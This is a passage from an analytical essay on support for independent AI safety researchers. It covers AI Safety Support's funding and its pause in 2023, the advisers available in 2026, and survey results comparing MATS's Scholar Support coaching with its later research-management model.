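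The other large grant is harder to confirm. The EA Forum wiki entry *AI Safety Support (Organisation)* says that by July 2022 AISS had received $200,000 from the Future Fund, the grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. But the entry cites only the Future Fund's announcement of the grant, which doesn't prove that the money was paid. FTX went bankrupt that November and the Future Fund collapsed with it, leaving many people stranded partway through a career change. Open Philanthropy later provided $753,162 to help some of them with their plans.

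If all four grants were paid in full, they come to $505,000, of which $80,000 was for health coaching.

### The pause in July 2023

On 30 July 2023 Hepburn announced that AISS was on an indefinite pause and had already been paused for some time. He wrote that lack of funding was only part of the reason and that he wasn't looking for offers.

One commenter believed the cause was entirely money, and that a project can't just restart when funding arrives because unpaid people tend to leave. Asked whether it was burnout or lack of funds, Hepburn said it was both. AISS had run out of money while waiting for the Long-Term Future Fund to decide on its application. By then, even with full funding, he wouldn't have wanted to be running AISS the next time it needed to raise money.

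These accounts differ less than they seem to, because Hepburn's answer suggests that the prospect of more fundraising was a large part of what had worn him out.

A few days after the announcement, Hepburn learned that the decision had taken so long because the fund was also short of money. Bergal and colleagues report that it had $992,870.53 in reserve on 3 July 2023, about one month's spending at its recent rate. It had temporarily put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared its bar. Hepburn inferred, plausibly, that the fund would already have rejected AISS if it had fallen below the normal bar.

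The fund's silence may also have put off a private donor. A few weeks before the announcement, Hepburn had been talking to someone rich enough to fund AISS for a year, who hesitated mainly because the Long-Term Future Fund still hadn't decided. The donor assumed that the fund had plenty of money, so the delay must mean it knew something bad about AISS. Hepburn didn't know the fund was short of money either, so he couldn't correct this. If the fund had told him that it liked AISS but couldn't afford to support it, the donor might have stepped in, which Hepburn pointed out would also have eased the fund's own shortage.

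For that reason, he asked funders for better communication more than for faster decisions. Better communication probably would not have saved AISS permanently, given how he felt about the next round of fundraising, but it could have allowed a year to find a successor. He had left open the possibility that someone else might run AISS one day.

After the service ended, AI Safety Support Ltd continued to sponsor other people's projects, including stipends for scholars in the MATS programme. Its revenue grew from $3.0 million in 2022 to $5.7 million in 2023, in Australian dollars. CivicGraph puts its annual giving at $4.7 million, so it passed most of the money on to others. The AI Alignment Slack stayed open too, although Hepburn hoped somebody else would take it over. His next project, Ashgro, was also a fiscal sponsor.

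### Where individuals can get advice in 2026

When AISS closed, one commenter hoped that AI Safety Quest, a volunteer organisation, would take over several of its main duties. AI Safety Quest still offers free calls in which volunteers direct people to suitable resources and communities. It is one of 19 active advisers on AISafety.com's *Advisors* page, last updated on 16 March 2026. Bryce, who announced the page, said that many people who want to work on AI safety don't know such calls exist, and that he owed his job largely to a call with 80,000 Hours.

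There seems to be enough demand. *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post* describes a post that drew 27 requests for calls in 12 days, even though its author took down the booking calendar after the first day.

Newcomers have far more choice of advisers than in 2020. There are separate advisers for civil servants, management consultants, students choosing a thesis and mid-career professionals in Germany. The list marks three more as inactive. One of these, Arkose, used to offer machine-learning professionals personalised calls of 30 to 45 minutes, as it described in *Offering AI safety support calls for ML professionals*.

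Someone who already has a grant and is stuck in month three will find much less help. AISafety.com classes 15 of the 19 active advisers as helping with careers or with how to contribute. The other four are a specialist in grants and tax, a specialist in AI law, a trained counsellor who coaches people on personal effectiveness, and Gurkenglas, who advises on mathematics, code and alignment research and is generally happy to have several calls with the same person. Of the advisers listed, Gurkenglas is the closest to the patient mentor rmoehn wanted.

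Some career advisers offer a second conversation, but it can be months away. AI Safety Poland offers a 30-minute consultation and a possible second call six to twelve months later to track progress, by which time many grants would be over.

Regular free coaching exists outside the field. Overcome, which trains people with a psychology background to give mental health support, advertised six free sessions to the EA community in *Free Habit Change Coaching*. Clients rated their sessions 4.8 out of 5 on average over 3,348 sessions, though this measures satisfaction, not how much clients changed. Overcome acknowledges that its coaches know little about their clients' work, and says most of the value comes from accountability, motivation and knowing how people change their habits.

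## Coaching and research management inside the MATS programme

MATS places early-career researchers with senior ones, who mentor them through an AI safety project. In summer 2023 it had 60 scholars and 15 mentors. Most of the scholars spent eight weeks in an office in Berkeley, California, and 25 of them then continued their projects for about four months in a looser "extension phase".

Rocket, Gil and colleagues, who ran the programme, asked scholars what they might otherwise have done that summer. Half said independent research and 46% said studying on their own, with more than one answer allowed. So MATS coached many people who might have been working alone on a grant. But at MATS they also had a mentor, an office full of colleagues and a talk to give at the end, which left less for a coach to add.

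### Scholar Support and its separation from evaluation

In winter 2022-23, MATS introduced a coaching service called Scholar Support. Mentors often had only one or two hours a week for their scholars, and they spent that time on technical questions. They also weren't necessarily the best people to ask about careers or procrastination.

Mentors also evaluated the scholars. To enter the extension phase, a scholar needed a mentor's endorsement, a good grade on a written research plan and, ideally, a grant from an outside funder, who might also ask for the mentor's opinion. A scholar who had been stuck for weeks thus had good reason not to tell their mentor. MATS wanted coaches to help with problems that scholars wouldn't take to their mentors, so it "air-gapped" the coaching: coaches didn't share what they heard with anyone who evaluated scholars. Independent researchers face a similar problem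 when the funder they might ask for advice will also decide on their next grant.

Five coaches worked on Scholar Support in summer 2023, and meetings with them were optional. Of the 60 scholars, 49 booked a total of 197 meetings, which took 160 hours. Ten scholars used half of those hours, about an hour a week each, while the other 39 averaged roughly two hours over the whole summer. Each coach had only about four hours of meetings a week, though the team also held office hours on writing and presentations.

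Only 28 scholars gave written feedback. Of these, 28% said career planning had been particularly helpful, 25% mentioned prioritising tasks, and 10%, or about three people, mentioned being held accountable. The last figure is low for a service of this kind, but scholars already had a weekly mentor meeting and a research plan due halfway through. People with no deadlines might have answered differently.

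Rocket and colleagues borrowed two of Bye's survey questions. On average, scholars who used the service valued it as much as a $3,705 grant, but the median was $750. One scholar answered $40,000 and confirmed that it wasn't a typo. If about 30 people answered, as the totals for the other question imply, that answer made up more than a third of the combined value.

Scholars estimated that they had gained an average of 22 productive hours over the eight weeks. The median was eight hours, or about four a month, compared with 12.5 to 20 a month for Bye's clients. Both figures are self-reported, but Bye's clients had looked for a coach, and usually paid for one, so they probably had more to fix.

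The survey also asked whether mentors could have done the coaches' job. 15% of scholars thought their mentor, given enough time, could have provided nearly all of the value of coaching, 50% some of it and 35% little or none. More than half doubted that their mentor would have spent the extra time if asked. Scholars who credited their mentor with a smaller share of the programme's value tended to report gaining more hours from coaching. Coaching might make up for limited mentoring, which would be encouraging for people with no mentor, but anyone who got a lot out of coaching would also naturally credit their mentor with a smaller share.

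### From optional coaching to weekly management

By the end of that summer, the coaches suspected that strict confidentiality was preventing people from sharing useful information. Mentors would have liked to know how their scholars were doing. Coaches could have helped scholars better if they had known what the mentors wanted, especially when a mentor's research plans changed.

That autumn, MATS tried an alternative with Ethan Perez, one of its mentors. A staff member in London held a compulsory weekly check-in with each of Perez's scholars and asked about progress, obstacles, computing needs and any feedback for Perez. The staff member turned the answers into a weekly report, which Perez said provided "almost all of the value" of his own one-to-one check-ins. The staff member could also spot problems that several of Perez's scholars shared. Under Scholar Support, those scholars might have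 had different coaches, none of whom would have seen the pattern.

MATS made this its main form of support in winter 2023-24 and called it research management. In *About my Job*, Cameron Holmes, who did the job in London in 2025, describes meeting each scholar weekly for about half an hour. They discussed progress and well-being, criticised plans for experiments, set goals for the next week and worked out what to ask the mentor. Holmes spent about another hour per scholar on tasks such as reading drafts, helping with grant applications and preparing notes for the mentor. Deep technical knowledge often wasn't necessary, Holmes found, because asking about priorities and uncertainties could help even when they discussed a project in the abstract. But Holmes warned that too much support and too little criticism early on could send a scholar down an unfruitful path.

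The separation from evaluation became much weaker. MATS planned for managers to summarise scholars' progress and obstacles for mentors with the scholar's consent, and Holmes removed anything sensitive from the notes. Scholars therefore had to trust their manager to know what was sensitive. One winter scholar most valued having someone they could "safely talk with" about dilemmas. One mentor liked hearing from the manager in case there was anything the scholar wasn't saying directly. To satisfy both, a manager has to judge correctly which worries to repeat.

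MATS recognised that scholars might be afraid to ask for help, so it gave nearly all of them a manager by default. This spared them from drawing attention to themselves by requesting one, but a scholar may still hesitate to tell the manager about a problem. MATS also had a separate community manager for conflicts and emotional support, and kept that role apart from evaluation "when appropriate".

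Managers now pass information further up the organisation. MATS's job advertisement *Senior Research Manager* (2026) says the successful applicant will meet a director every week and "surface scholars and projects at risk". Managers also evaluate mentors, and for the winter 2024-25 programme MATS used their ratings of returning mentors to help decide how many scholars each mentor should get. These are sensible ways to run a large programme, and an early warning could get a struggling scholar more help. But scholars have more reason than in 2023 to wonder who else will hear if they admit to a manager that they have had a bad month.

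### Did management work better than coaching?

The table gives the main survey results for both services. Scholars in summer 2023 answered for eight weeks, and those in winter 2023-24 for ten.

| | Scholar Support, summer 2023: scholars | Research management, winter 2023-24: scholars | Research management, winter 2023-24: mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant-equivalent value, mean | $3,705 | $1,711 | $5,900 |
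| Grant-equivalent value, median | $750 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Productive hours gained, mean | 22 | 21 | 8.9 |
| Productive hours gained, median | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Extra work accomplished, mean | not asked | 14% | 12% |
| Extra work accomplished, median | not asked | 10% | 10% |
| Net Promoter Score | 28 | 23 | 7 |

The figures for hours gained in the summer and winter summaries are not directly comparable, because the summer summary gives the mean, 22, and the winter summary gives the median, 10. A reader of both might think that the benefit had halved. Comparing the summer's mean value of $3,705 with the winter's median of $1,000 would be even more misleading.

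The median value rose by a third from summer to winter. The mean fell by more than half, but one $40,000 answer had inflated the summer mean. In both programmes, the median gain was one hour a week and scholars' average likelihood of recommending the service was 7.9 out of 10. The winter averages appear to include a few people who never met a manager, whereas the summer questions went only to people who had used a coach. There is no clear sign that scholars got more out of management than they had out of coaching.

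The winter answers aren't very consistent with each other either. MATS considered hours gained and extra work accomplished to be much the same question, but ten hours is only 2.5% of a ten-week programme at 40 hours a week, while the median scholar reported accomplishing 10% more. Perhaps managers mainly helped scholars spend the same hours on better things, as Bye hoped to do, or perhaps scholars estimated badly.

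The better argument for the change is its benefit to mentors, who had received no regular reports from Scholar Support. Mentors valued research management at $88,000 in total, nearly as much as the scholars' total of $95,810, though there were far fewer mentors. MATS suggests that this may be partly because mentors earn more. The mentors' NPS was only 7, but all but one said they would continue with their manager, and that one wanted a different manager. One mentor switched from group to individual meetings after the manager passed on scholars' feedback. Another said that the manager's check-ins brought up small problems and dissatisfactions that the mentor would otherwise have caught much later, if at all.

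Most mentors (57%) said they probably wouldn't have spent the time to provide this support themselves. Because mentors are scarce, saving a mentor a few hours may be worth more to the field than saving a scholar the same amount of time.

Not everyone needed a research manager. One experienced researcher working on a solo project got some help with the research plan but otherwise didn't think the meetings were a good use of time. About 7% of scholars thought their mentor would probably have stepped in and done the job better. Forty percent of the mentors who had a manager suggested the manager could use more research experience, which MATS then made a key factor in hiring.

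### When mentors step back

The extension phase is closer to independent research than the main programme, because mentors are less involved and there are fewer events and deadlines. MATS followed 36 scholars who took part in the extension from April to July 2024 in London, Berkeley or remotely. It found that research management was more helpful in the extension than in the main programme, largely because scholars had less involvement from mentors and had to be more independent. This suggests that a researcher with no mentor would also benefit, though the evidence comes from interviews and surveys with only 16 and 18 replies.

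Some scholars still had trouble with motivation and productivity. Junior scholars often didn't know what to ask a manager for, since they had hardly ever had one. Feedback from the cohort included a request for managers to be more proactive so that nobody would "fall through the cracks", and MATS thought managers should consider being more directive. An optional coach who waits for scholars to book a call probably suits this group least.

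### The service in 2026

Research management has since become a large part of MATS. In November 2026, MATS's staff page listed 28 research managers, compared with five coaches in summer 2023. They include former physicists, software engineers and diplomats, and a few have worked as coaches. MATS's *Research Manager* (2026), another job advertisement, lists theory, engineering, communication and management as the four areas in which a manager might have expertise. It includes providing "structure and accountability" under management, so the work an independent researcher might hire a productivity coach to do is now one part of a broader job.

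More recently, Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, reported that scholars on average think research management helps them get 18% more done. If they are right, each manager, working with about six scholars, would add roughly as much as one extra scholar. Filan thinks it is plausible, but not obvious, that the figure can be taken at face value. It is slightly higher than the 14% average from winter 2023-24, but it is still the scholars' own estimate, with no comparison group.

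The advertised salary for a research manager in Berkeley is $130,000 to $180,000, or about $75 an hour at the midpoint. At Holmes's hour and a half per scholar per week, ten weeks of management would cost around $1,100 in salary, close to the median winter scholar's valuation of $1,000. If a manager's whole salary for those weeks were divided among six scholars, the cost would be nearly $5,000 each, but managers also do other work, such as running events and improving the programme's systems. Giving an independent researcher the same hour and a half a week for fifty weeks would cost about $5,600 before overheads, about a sixth of an average Long-Term Future Fund grant in the year to March 2023.

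### Support after the programme

Many scholars work alone after the programme. In a 2024 MATS survey, 29% of the 72 alumni who replied were doing independent alignment research, which one called "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Of the 18 who replied about five months after the 2024 extension, a third were independent and three had no work.

Alumni of that extension wanted mentoring, research management and career coaching to continue after it ended. MATS was unsure whether this would be cost-effective. It preferred to improve career coaching before people left and thought peer support groups looked promising, given its limited staff. Many alumni also found it helpful to stay in the MATS Slack, where they could hear about jobs and find collaborators. In the 2024 survey, 46% chose introductions to collaborators as support that would be valuable, and 39% chose job recommendations.

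Alumni also don't seem to see coaching as the main reason for their later success. In *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an unsigned analysis of survey data, 13 respondents credited one-to-one support from the MATS team, while 32 credited better skills, 30 a stronger résumé and 24 professional connections.

In August 2026, MATS opened applications for a Residency lasting 6 to 24 months. It is mainly for experienced researchers, but one of its three tracks is also open to MATS alumni who temporarily can't join a leading AI company. Residents will keep control of their research and get support at key decision points. Each will agree on an individual plan with MATS, which will include a peer accountability partner "where applicable". The first residents will start in early 2027.
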